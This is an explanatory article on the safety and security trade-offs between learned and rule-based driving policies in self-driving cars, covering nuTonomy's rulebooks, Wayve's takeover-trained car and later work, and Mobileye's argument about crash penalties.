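# Safety and security problems in teaching self-driving cars by trial and correction instead of explicit rules

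## Teaching a car to drive and writing rules for it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The driving policy is the part of that software that turns what the car senses into steering, speed or a planned path. Engineers can write the policy as explicit logic, which makes a rule-based system, or have a computer adjust a neural network (a formula with millions of tunable numbers) until it drives acceptably. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the second approach to ALVINN, a 1989 network that turned images of the road into steering commands. Learned policies now drive commercial taxis and private cars. They are harder to guarantee, test, repair and protect from tampering than written code, though written code also fails on the road.

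A car on a narrow street has to get past a parked van that covers part of the lane. This small task illustrates most of the difference between teaching a car to drive and writing rules for it.

### The van under written rules

A rule-based system usually deals with the van in stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes as a pipeline. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light) collect raw data. Perception software identifies the van, an oncoming cyclist and the free road between them. Prediction software forecasts where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. "Rule-based" refers to how the system makes decisions, and its perception stage is often a trained network.

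nuTonomy, a company that piloted automated taxis in Singapore, published an unusually clear account of how the planning rules can work. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function that scores how badly a path violates it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities among them. One of their examples has an obstacle on the route and four paths open to the car. With the van as the obstacle, the scores are these:

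| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the van | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a: run up to the van and stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
| c: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer still |
| d: cross the line on a wider path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Being blocked ranks as the worst violation and path length as the mildest, so the car's choice depends on the two rules in between. If staying in lane outranks keeping clear of obstacles, the car takes path b. If keeping clear of obstacles ranks higher, it takes path c, choosing it over d because it is shorter. An engineer can swap the two priorities with a single edit and predict the effect in this scene.

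Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a similar ranked list in simulation. Its rules, from most to least important, were: avoid collisions, don't cross a solid line, don't cross a dashed line, stay aligned with the lane, drive at 2 metres per second or more, and drive at 15 or less. When the simulated car approached a stationary vehicle too fast to stop, it crossed the dashed line if the next lane had a gap and moved onto the shoulder if it had none. When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped, because the list ranks breaking the minimum speed as a lesser fault than crossing a line. The list has no equivalent of nuTonomy's rule about being blocked, so, read literally, it would keep the car behind a van blocking its lane for as long as the van stayed there. This gap is easy to find in the written rules if someone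 thinks to check for it.

Traffic law adds exceptions. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers generally must not cross double white lines in the middle of the road, but they may do so if the nearer line is broken, if they are turning into a side road or property, or if it is safe and they are passing a stationary vehicle (*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, 2021). A van waiting in a queue is also stationary, and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) needed an extra rule for this case. Its path search does not plan a way round a stopped vehicle that is centred in the lane and aligned with it, because the vehicle may only be waiting in traffic. A later stage deals with that vehicle instead.

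### The van and a policy trained by copying

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, did this at Wayve, a London company, with about 30 hours of driving in one European city. Each recorded moment i pairs an observation oᵢ (the camera images) and a route command cᵢ (left, right or straight on) with the human's action aᵢ. Training searches for the network settings that minimise

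Σᵢ L( π(oᵢ, cᵢ), aᵢ )

where π is the policy and L measures the distance between its action and the human's. Nobody specifies a clearance from parked vans. If the recorded drivers usually left a metre, leaving a metre keeps the sum small.

On streets with real traffic, the best of Wayve's versions averaged 306 metres between interventions. Versions with one camera and with three both took up poor positions behind parked cars near turns, where they had no room to correct. Hawke and colleagues attribute this to low image resolution and an overly simple representation of motion. They also describe how a network that receives the car's current speed as an input can learn to output the same speed again, because the two nearly always match in recordings. The car then cannot start from a standstill, so if it stopped behind the van, it would stay there. Veer's list could produce the same symptom,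 but an engineer could find the missing rule and add it, which is not possible with the network. To prevent this kind of fault with motion data from the cameras, Wayve corrupted that data with random noise about half the time during training, so that the network had to draw on other evidence.

Copying has a more general weakness called distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it is used in. Good drivers rarely end up at an angle 20 centimetres from a van's mirror, so recordings contain few examples of getting out of that position. A car that drifts slightly too close is then in a situation for which its policy has little data, so it makes more errors and drifts further off course. Guan and colleagues note that such errors can compound into a collision.

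An open-loop test cannot reveal this because it only compares the policy's outputs with a recording, which follows the human's path whatever the policy does. A closed-loop test can, because the policy's actions determine what it senses next. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Of Wayve's three main versions, the one that matched the recordings worst drove furthest between interventions.

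### The van, a reward and a person at the wheel

Reinforcement learning trains by trial, adjusting the policy to collect more of a numerical reward. The state, written s, is the description of the situation that the policy works from; in driving it often contains the car's position, velocity and heading, according to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The action a is what the policy outputs, typically an acceleration and a steering angle. The reward r(s, a) is a number that designers attach to taking action a in state s. The policy π maps states to actions, a = π(s), or in many systems gives each action a probability, π(a|s). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

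R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its face value.

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a simulator reward: points for forward progress and for speed, −5 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road and +10 for reaching the destination. Under this reward, a car earns nothing while it waits behind the van. If the collision term has a weight of 1 and a scrape does not end the run, a car that scrapes the van and then arrives earns a net +5 from the collision and arrival terms before discounting, so the policy that scrapes scores higher than the one that waits. The designers can raise the penalty or add hard constraints, which are conditions that planned motion must meet even when doing so lowers the reward. Mobileye,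 a driver-assistance company, has argued that designers must add such constraints.

Trial also involves error. An untrained policy discovers that 20 centimetres is too close by trying 20 centimetres, which is one reason why much of this training happens in simulators. On a real road a safety driver can limit the damage: a person in the test car who watches it and takes over when it errs. A takeover, or disengagement, is the moment when automated driving stops and that person takes control. Wayve trained a car this way in 2018, and Li and colleagues did so more recently on the campus roads of Tianjin University. The action that reaches the wheels in their set-up is

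a = I × a(human) + (1 − I) × a(policy)

with I equal to 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy steers too close to the van and the driver pulls away from it. The training software assigns the driver's action in that state a value of +1 and the overridden action −1. It then spreads those values to moments that nobody labelled, by estimating each moment's value from the discounted value of the next. On the real vehicle these labels replaced the reward altogether.

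At first the vehicle moved almost at random and the driver took over often. After roughly two hours of training, it could complete its route alone, and on a second route it passed a stationary vehicle. The method was also tested in simulation, using a safety measure that is in effect a count of collisions. The total was about 32 during training, compared with about 7,400 for the algorithm it builds on, which had no human involvement and drove twenty times as much. This difference is a strong argument for involving a person in training, though two campus routes provide little evidence about rare events.

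Drivers' corrections can be wrong. Drivers sometimes take over too late, or when the car's plan was fine, and a policy that copies a late swerve learns to swerve late. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeover recordings from three Chinese cities. They made versions of each correction that began earlier, in half-second steps, and trained a second network to score these against other possible paths. When an alternative scored clearly better than the recording, the alternative became the new training target. In closed-loop tests on reconstructed real scenes, this method raised the success rate from 70.87% to 81.60%, while copying the unmodified recordings raised it only to 75.30%.

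### Most cars mix the two

*How do you teach a driverless car to drive?*, by Welsh, reports that nuTonomy used machine learning for many jobs, but not to decide what the car ought to do. That division can shift, since Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from data while giving fixed safety rules priority over it.

Tesla went much further in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of written code with a single network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. This approach is called end-to-end driving, in which one trained network, or a chain of networks trained jointly, turns sensor input into driving output. Designs under this label vary considerably. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its components jointly, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driver that learns by reinforcement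 in simulation. Waymo's network also outputs information an engineer can inspect, such as objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. However, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "AI-based". Nvidia's design runs an end-to-end policy beside a classical rule-based stack and switches to the rule-based stack when confidence drops.

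So the question of whether the software is learned or rule-based applies separately to the component that detects the van, the one that picks a path round it, and any that can veto the path.

### The case for learning and the case for rules

The van might have its hazard lights on while its driver unloads into the road, a cyclist comes through the gap and a police officer waves traffic on. Nobody can write a rule for every such combination; Nebot and Berrio Perez call the space of driving scenarios effectively unbounded. It is also hard to choose what the rules should refer to. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues that engineers cannot simply list the variables that make a good driver. In the same article, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy says that the company's older modular code was easier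 to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". One such value judgement is how long to wait behind the van while a queue builds up, which a learned policy can pick up from thousands of drivers. Some test results also favour learned planners. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) put more realistic traffic into a widely used simulation benchmark, rule-based planners scored lower than before and learned planners scored higher.

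The advantage of rules is clearest after something has gone wrong. If the car has scraped the van, an engineer can look up which rules applied and which one was overridden, and change that one. nuTonomy's Doug Parker, whom Welsh quotes, said that formal logic makes it "very easy" to go back and ask why the car did what it did. A neural network's decision comes from a pattern across millions of numbers, none of which an engineer can read as "leave a metre". In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe writes that such systems gain the ability to handle unfamiliar information but lose the ability to account for their actions. Engineers can retrain the network on more vans, but that may also change how it behaves around buses. Rule-based planners can also drive well. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports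 that one more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in closed-loop tests. Look gave the same learned perception to sixteen textbook planners and to the learned planner of UniAD, a published end-to-end model. In 80 simulated scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the best textbook planner hit it in 13.

These results favor neither side overall. Seven of Look's sixteen planners scored below UniAD's, the best had no advantage against cars that steered at it, and one newer learned model scored higher overall. Rules also become harder to read as they multiply, since six ranked rules allow 64 combinations of kept and broken. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based planner and a largely learned one on 1,118 simulated scenarios, and each had 25 at-fault collisions. The count fell to 16 when *Mosaic* ran both planners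 together, rejected any path that a shared written check predicted would end in a collision, and braked hard when neither path passed.

### Safety and security

Harm from a self-driving car is a security failure if an attacker causes it and a safety failure otherwise. A car that hits a white van because its perception software missed the van in low sun has had a safety failure, but the same crash is a security failure if somebody stuck a pattern on the van's doors to make the software miss it. The pattern is an adversarial input, something altered on purpose so that a trained model misreads it. Data poisoning is an earlier attack, in which someone tampers with training data or feedback so that the trained model misbehaves, for example by adding recordings of drivers passing white vans far too closely.

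Written rules protect against some of this. Censi and colleagues argue that if fixed safety rules are in place, a car can learn from data how much clearance to leave without compromising safety, even if the data are adversarial. That holds only while the car detects the obstacle, and even a rule-based planner may rely on a trained network to detect obstacles. Rules also give attackers new openings, because anyone who knows that a car will never cross a solid line can strand it by blocking its lane with a parked van. Millions of uneventful miles provide a good deal of evidence about ordinary accidents but little about attacks, because an attacker deliberately picks rare situations.

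Five questions help in judging a car that learned some of its driving. Did it learn the whole task or one component? Who corrected it, and how good were the corrections? What went wrong, or could? How would anyone detect the problem, before or after a crash? Would written rules have done better? A fair answer to the last question compares the learned driving with rules that engineers would have written beforehand, because it is easy to write a rule after a crash that would have prevented it.

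## Wayve's 2018 car that learned from its safety driver's takeovers

In 2018 Wayve gave a neural network with random settings control of a small electric car, and a safety driver's takeovers taught it to stay in lane. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) calls this the first demonstration on a real car of deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network with several layers. According to the paper, a 2007 experiment had used reinforcement learning to teach a car to follow a GPS path where there were no obstacles. Wayve's car used the image from one forward-facing camera, its own speed and its steering angle, without a path to follow, a map or a lane detector.

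The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seater weighing 500 kg, and it drove on a 250-metre private road. The policy chose a steering angle and a target speed ten times a second, and a conventional controller adjusted the throttle to match that speed. An episode, one continuous stretch of driving under the policy, ended when the safety driver used the brake, throttle or steering, switched the automation off or pressed the emergency stop. It also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The driver then returned the car to the middle of the lane for the next episode.

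### How a takeover trains the policy

The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and rewards stopped when the episode ended. Speed added up over time is distance, so without discounting, the best policy is the one that travels furthest before a takeover.

Wayve used an off-the-shelf algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, π(s). The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward that the car will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows the actor from then on. The software stores every step of driving, and training adjusts the critic until, as nearly as possible,

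Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ₊₁ + γ(1 − d) Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

where d is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. Suppose the car moves at a steady 2 metres per second and γ is 0.9, the value Wayve used. The last step before a takeover is worth 2, because nothing follows it. The step before that is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and the one before that 5.42. A step with no takeover anywhere ahead is worth 20. The critic thus comes to give low values to positions near the edge of the road, and training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates higher. A takeover carries no penalty of its own and costs the car only the rewards it would have collected afterwards.

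After each episode, the onboard computer made 250 adjustments, each based on 64 stored steps, favoring steps where the critic's estimate had been least accurate. This took about 25 seconds, about 10 of which the driver needed anyway to reposition the car.

An actor that always takes its currently preferred action never tries anything better. During training Wayve therefore added random noise to the actor's output:

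xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

Here xₜ is the noise at step t, εₜ is a new random number drawn from a bell curve, σ sets the size of the random changes, and θ sets how fast the noise returns to its average, μ. With θ at 0.6, the value that worked best in simulation, 40% of any deviation from the average carries over to the next step, so each noise value partly depends on the one before it.

The safety driver ran the session by choosing among four tasks. "Train" drove the car with noise and updated the networks afterwards. "Test" drove it without noise or updates. If an episode had ended for a reason other than bad driving, often because another driver wanted to use the road, "Undo" deleted it and restored the networks to their earlier state. "Done" ended the session.

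### Results on 250 metres of road

Wayve trained one version that fed the camera's pixels directly into the networks and another that first compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the original. For comparison, Wayve also ran a policy that output random noise and one that drove straight at constant speed.

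| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | – | – | – | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | – | 0 |

For the two baselines, the distance per takeover is 250 metres divided by the number of takeovers. The pixel version's 143.2 metres does not fit that formula and is probably how far the car drove before its one takeover.

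The car learned to steer, since a car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers on the same road. It also cannot have memorised the whole route, because the version with compressed images trained on only 195.5 metres of driving, so at least 54 metres of the test route were new to it. But one clean run of 250 metres is weak evidence of reliability. If takeovers occur at random, a car that needs one every 83 metres on average still has a 5% chance of a clean run, and Kendall and colleagues report the best performance of each version. They did not test a hand-written lane-keeping program on the same road, so the experiment does not show whether learning worked better than rules would have.

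Wayve did much of the tuning in a simulator of country roads that it built for the purpose, where the policy learned to follow a lane within ten episodes. The simulator was a good guide to the algorithm's settings, but it didn't show how much image compression would help in the real car. Compression made little difference in simulation, but it cut training from 35 episodes to 11 on the real road, where the images were more varied.

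### Safety problems with learning from takeovers

Wayve's car made its mistakes on a road, where the random policy needed a takeover about every 7 metres. At 10 km/h, the car covers that distance in less than three seconds. At 50 km/h, the safety driver would have about half a second. This was tolerable because of three safeguards that people, rather than the policy, had provided: a private road, a light car and a speed cutoff.

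The noise made supervision harder. Kendall and colleagues describe "a direct trade-off" between the noise's usefulness and the safety driver's comfort. Weak noise that returns quickly to its average is easier to anticipate, while stronger noise takes the car into more kinds of situation. In the settings carried over from the simulator, the noise lost half its strength over 250 episodes, so it still had 91% after 35 episodes. The underlying policy improved during the session, but the driver had to supervise a car that was almost as erratic as at the start. A driver who cannot tell deliberate noise from the beginning of a real failure may react late or take over unnecessarily, and an unnecessary takeover trains the critic to assign a low value to a good position.

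The policy was also short-sighted. With γ at 0.9 and ten decisions a second, a reward one second away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its full value, a reward two seconds away for 12% and one three seconds away for 4%. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps, so the policy's effective horizon was about one second, or less than 3 metres at 10 km/h.

That is enough to follow a lane slowly, but it would distort behaviour in traffic. Suppose a car with this reward comes to a red light. If it drives on and the safety driver takes over one second later, it collects a discounted reward of about 6.5 times its speed. If it waits n steps and then drives on without a takeover, it collects 0.9ⁿ × 10 times its speed, which drops below 6.5 once the wait exceeds 0.4 seconds. Running the light therefore earns more reward than almost any real wait. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the break-even wait to about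 23 seconds, still shorter than many red lights. A longer horizon also makes learning harder, because the algorithm must work out which of many earlier actions earned a given reward.

The reward also doesn't distinguish minor errors from grave ones. Drifting onto a verge and swerving at a cyclist both end the episode and carry the same penalty. A car that could choose its own route could also raise its score by avoiding situations that tend to cause takeovers. *Learning to Drive in a Day* gives the example of right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. The paper suggests making the reward depend on the route command, but leaves this for later work.

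The training signal weakens as the car improves, because the safety driver takes over less often. The random policy produced 136 takeovers per kilometre. A car that needed one takeover every 10,000 km would have to drive 10 million km to produce a thousand, and those would come from rare and varied situations, with few examples of each. Kendall and colleagues call the reward "incredibly sparse" and expect the signal to weaken in this way.

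Under this method, good driving means whatever the safety driver doesn't interrupt. Wayve's driver was to take over when the car had left its lane and could not recover, but drivers will judge that point differently, and their choices affect what the car learns. In the simulator, ending episodes conservatively produced a better policy. A driver who looks away, as the one in Uber's fatal 2018 crash did, gives the software the same signal as one who approves, and a malicious driver could give false corrections. Using the undo step also requires judgement. It sensibly kept irrelevant interruptions out of the data, but deleting episodes in which another vehicle appeared meant the car learned nothing from meeting one.

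### The projection that a fleet would reach 99% in a month

Wayve expected the method to scale. *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*, an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke, quotes the company asking readers to imagine a fleet whose software starts at 95% of the quality of a human driver. The software might reach 96% after a day of learning from takeovers, 98% after a week and 99% after a month. After a few months, the company suggested, it "may be super-human".

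It is unclear what the percentages measure. If 95% means that the car handles 95 of every 100 situations that a human handles, then going from 95% to 99% cuts both failures and takeovers per kilometre to a fifth, so the fleet would have to make its last and hardest gains with the least feedback. Even 99% is poor on this reading, since a car that fails in one situation out of a hundred would fail many times on an ordinary trip. If 95% instead means that the car travels 95% as far as a human between serious errors, it would be nearly as safe as a human on the first day, and none of Wayve's 2018 results came close to that.

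The best available check is the imitation experiment that Wayve ran in 2019, in which Hawke and colleagues trained the same single-camera model on different amounts of human driving:

| Share of the 30 hours of training data | Metres per intervention |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 44 |
| 50% | 67 |
| 75% | 154 |
| 100% | 222 |

More data clearly helped, but these figures don't show how much further the car would improve. If distance per intervention follows a power law fitted to the first and last rows of the table, ten more doublings of the training data would raise it to about 700 km. If each doubling adds only the 155 metres that the last one added, it would stay under 2 km. Even the trend within the table is uncertain. The model trained on the least data had only two test runs, covering under a kilometre. Wayve also made the smaller data sets by discarding the most recent recordings, and all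 the models drove better in conditions close to those of the recording period. The change of season between recording and testing may therefore explain some of the worse results from models trained on less data.

Wayve's December 2019 company post, *Learned urban driving*, is far more cautious than the projection. It says that the system's performance was not "near a human driver" and that the company did not know where the gains from more data would level off. *Learning to Drive in a Day* had warned that a super-human driver would probably need a better reward than distance between takeovers. The projection was about a fleet learning from takeovers, and it remains untested in that form because by 2019 Wayve was training its cars mainly in other ways.

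### From takeovers to copying

Wayve first moved away from learning on the road by training a network on recorded driving to predict how a scene changes, then using reinforcement learning to train a driving policy inside those predictions. A person no longer had to sit through every mistake, but the policy could only be as good as the predictions. Packt Hub reports that the recordings came from sunny days in Cambridge and that the resulting car could still drive in the rain.

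New Atlas described a Wayve Twizy that steered jerkily and never passed 11 mph in its video, and presented corrections as the only human input. Wayve said that the car it demonstrated on a chosen route in February 2019 had learned by copying recorded human driving. Demonstrations give the system a target at every moment, while a takeover gives it only one signal per failure, but errors can compound when a system learns by copying.

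Wayve now used takeovers to evaluate the policy, not to train it. The cars drove 34.4 km under automation, and the safety driver still decided what counted as an intervention. When following a vehicle that stopped occasionally, the three-camera version stopped behind it in 65% of attempts. Adding information about motion raised this to 81%, which still left the car far from ready to drive without a safety driver.

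Copying was also harder because ordinary driving data is uneven. Most of it shows a car going straight or standing still, and according to the company's post, a model trained naively on it drives straight on at the average speed, much like the second baseline of 2018. Wayve therefore gave more weight to rarer combinations of speed and steering. Learning everything from driving alone also worked poorly. Versions that learned to see and drive together from random settings went only 30 metres per intervention, against 222 for a comparable version whose perception network was first trained on labelled research images. The versions that started from random settings did worst in bright sunlight, which they had hardly encountered in the winter recordings.

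The post concluded that a robust policy needs both demonstrations and mistakes. It listed safety drivers' interventions and the corrective steering that followed as two of several signals. Hawke and colleagues likewise left learning from corrections to future work and called it vital. Other companies have since taken it up; the takeover recordings from Chinese cities are a recent example.

### How Wayve trains its cars now

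According to InfoQ (2022), Wayve's 2022 model MILE trained on 32 hours of driving in a simulator. It learned both to copy that driving and to predict how its own compressed picture of the scene would develop, so engineers could display and inspect the predicted future.

Wayve has since come to use far more data. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, its models train on tens of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) from the company's own chauffeurs and safety drivers and from the delivery vans of partners such as Asda and Ocado. A first stage, which the company calls pre-training, uses fleet video and simulated data to teach the models general knowledge of how scenes look and move. In a Microsoft article, Alex Persin, who leads that work, compares it to the 16 years of experience people have before their first driving lesson.

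Wayve also uses a model called GAIA to generate video of events too rare or dangerous to record, such as near-collisions. Its chief scientist, Jamie Shotton, says in a release carried by Automotive World that the second version allows far more tests of dangerous situations than real roads do. This addresses the danger of making mistakes in traffic and part of the problem of the fading signal, since engineers can produce as many near-collisions as they like. Whether a policy that handles generated near-collisions will also handle real ones depends on how realistic the generated video is. Tests in the 2018 simulator had already given a wrong estimate of the value of image compression, on a much simpler road.

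Elsewhere in the industry, reinforcement learning itself has moved into such simulators. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes how the Chinese carmaker added a policy output and a value output, the counterparts of Wayve's actor and critic, to an end-to-end driving model. The design broadly resembles Wayve's from 2018, but the model improves by driving without a safety driver inside a learned simulator that responds to its actions.

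### The safety argument

*Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes how Wayve's driving network produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths through it. Wayve's engineers think heavily programmed safety logic hinders the car in unusual situations. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, says such logic "becomes brittle" in those situations, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious.

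Waymo, which also uses end-to-end learning, told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale" and that it still needs coded rules and maps. Badrinarayanan's argument works well against writing a rule for every situation, but it is weaker against a short list of written limits on a learned policy, because those limits need not anticipate each situation in detail. A safety map from the driving network may also repeat that network's errors, for example by showing a clear path where the network has missed a cyclist. A separate check with its own sensing would be less likely to fail at the same moment.

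Nissan plans to use Wayve's system. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but says it is difficult to see how it makes decisions. Wayve has built a model called LINGO that narrates its driving and answers questions about it. These answers may help engineers, but a fluent explanation does not necessarily match the computation that steered the car.

University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) announced a standardised method, developed with Wayve, for testing the datasets used to train self-driving cars. The method addresses a weakness exposed by the 2019 experiment, in which cars trained on winter recordings were unprepared for spring sunlight. It can find gaps in a policy's training data, but good coverage does not prove that the policy learned the right response. Siddartha Khastgir, a Warwick professor, told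 Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but would not call either technology safer than the other.

### On the road in 2026

On 3 September 2026 Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers in London in electric Ford Mustang Mach-E cars. Wayve (2026) announced that riders could travel anywhere in the city except to its airports, whereas the 2018 car drove on 250 metres of private road. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 cars at the launch, each with a driver in the front seat. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for one year, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*.

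*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, a route that requires a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the journey. The drivers' presence therefore does not measure how good the software is. A separate permit scheme has allowed trials without a driver since 15 May, but no operator had completed the scheme's first stage in London when the service began. A fair test of the old projection would compare the London cars' takeover rate with how often human drivers make comparable errors on the same streets.

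Wayve is also moving into private cars. *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz plans to fit Wayve's system to new models within two years for what the companies call driving assistance. The deal was Wayve's third production deal for consumer cars in nine months. Nissan plans to put the system in its Elgrand van in Japan by March 2028. With driving assistance, the car's owner has to notice errors and take over, without the training of a professional safety driver.

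## Mobileye's argument that rewards alone cannot make a driver safe

As Wayve's 2018 car improved, it had fewer mistakes to learn from, and a car fit for sale should hardly ever crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), three researchers at Mobileye, had already argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that no choice of penalty solves this problem. They still wanted cars to learn, because merging and giving way involve negotiating with other drivers, and they thought hand-written responses to every case would be too simplistic. They proposed that reinforcement learning should choose what the car tries to do, while software that is not learned keeps it from hitting anything.

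### How large the penalty for a crash must be

Mobileye's example is overtaking. A drive without a crash earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well the overtaking goes, and a drive with a crash earns −r. If the policy crashes with probability p, crashes contribute only −pr to its expected reward.

Suppose p is one in a million and r is 1,000. Crashes then lower the policy's average reward by 0.001 per drive. The reward for a completed overtake can be up to 2 higher than for a failed one, so a reckless policy that completes one more overtake per thousand drives can gain 0.002 per drive, twice what it loses to crashes. To rule this out, pr must outweigh the ordinary rewards, so r must be far larger than 1/p.

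Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a crash probability of 10⁻⁹. In that case 1/p is 10⁹, and a penalty of 10¹⁰ makes the crash term −10, large enough to matter. But the variance of the reward (its average squared distance from its mean) is then approximately

pr² = 10⁻⁹ × (10¹⁰)² = 10¹¹

Training uses a sample of drives to estimate the expected reward and the best direction in which to adjust the network. The typical error in an average over n drives is √(variance/n). Rewards between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1, so reducing the error to 0.1 takes at most 100 drives if crashes are ignored, but about 10¹³ once they are included.

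Changing the penalty r doesn't help. The crash term is pr and the typical spread of the reward is r√p, so their ratio is √p, or about 0.00003, for any r. Algorithms often reduce variance by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, from each result, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

Apart from the variance problem, a policy that crashes once in 10⁹ drives must make about 10⁹ drives, on average, before the training data contain a single crash. Even after 10⁹ drives, there is a 37% chance that it has not crashed, in which case its crash record is the same as that of a policy that never will. The same arithmetic limits what test miles can prove about a finished car.

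The argument is sound for a system that learns about danger only from crashes, and only at the rate they naturally occur. Engineers can change both conditions. They can penalise near misses, which are more common, or fill a simulator with dangerous situations. Waymo's ChauffeurNet added penalties for bad outcomes to its imitation training. Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a simulator may predict one policy's crash rate accurately and still fail on the next. The new policy might, once in 10⁸ cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers but not the simulated ones. They also doubt that near misses are a good guide to the rarest and hardest crashes. The 2016 argument therefore shows that the knowledge of how to avoid rare crashes has to come from something other than the crashes themselves,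 but it doesn't prove that a learned driver must be unsafe.

### Learned desires and hard constraints

The 2016 design splits the policy into a learned function, which maps the situation to a set of "desires", and a planner with no learned parts, which turns the desires into a path. The paper's example is a double merge, where two streams of traffic join and some vehicles on each side need to cross to the other.

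The desires consist of a target speed, a target position across the road (the middle of a lane or the line between two lanes) and a label for every other vehicle: give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The planner converts these into penalties and looks for the path with the lowest total penalty. It represents each path as ten positions a tenth of a second apart. Suppose the car's path crosses a lorry's, and the car would reach the crossing point in 0.6 seconds and the lorry in 0.4. If the label is "give way", the car should arrive at least half a second after the lorry. It would arrive only 0.2 seconds after, so the path has a penalty of 0.3. If the label is "go ahead", the car should arrive at least half a second before the lorry, so the same path has a penalty of 0.7.

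The hard constraints rule out any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same moment. If the learned function wrongly decides to go ahead of the lorry, a path that would hit the lorry may score best, but the planner must still reject it because of these constraints. Mistakes in the learned part should therefore make the ride worse but not dangerous.

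A double merge takes about 25 seconds, or 250 decisions at ten a second. Long sequences also increase the variance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore organised the learned function as a graph of small choices, such as whether to change lane and then whether to go, push in or stay. The system could then learn some choices from episodes of two or three seconds, and engineers could see which choices the car had made.

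The networks first learned from human driving and then practised in a simulator. One group of simulated cars learned while another kept its policy fixed, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. The paper refers readers to videos of the results and gives no crash counts or comparisons with other methods. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called the test "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment" because the software and data were proprietary.

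This design's safety depends on its constraints, which had a serious gap. Each path lasted only one second. At the paper's example speed of 16 metres per second, the car travels 16 metres in that time but needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². A path could therefore be free of collisions and still leave the car unable to avoid one after the path ended. The collision check also relied on predictions of what other drivers would do.

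### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

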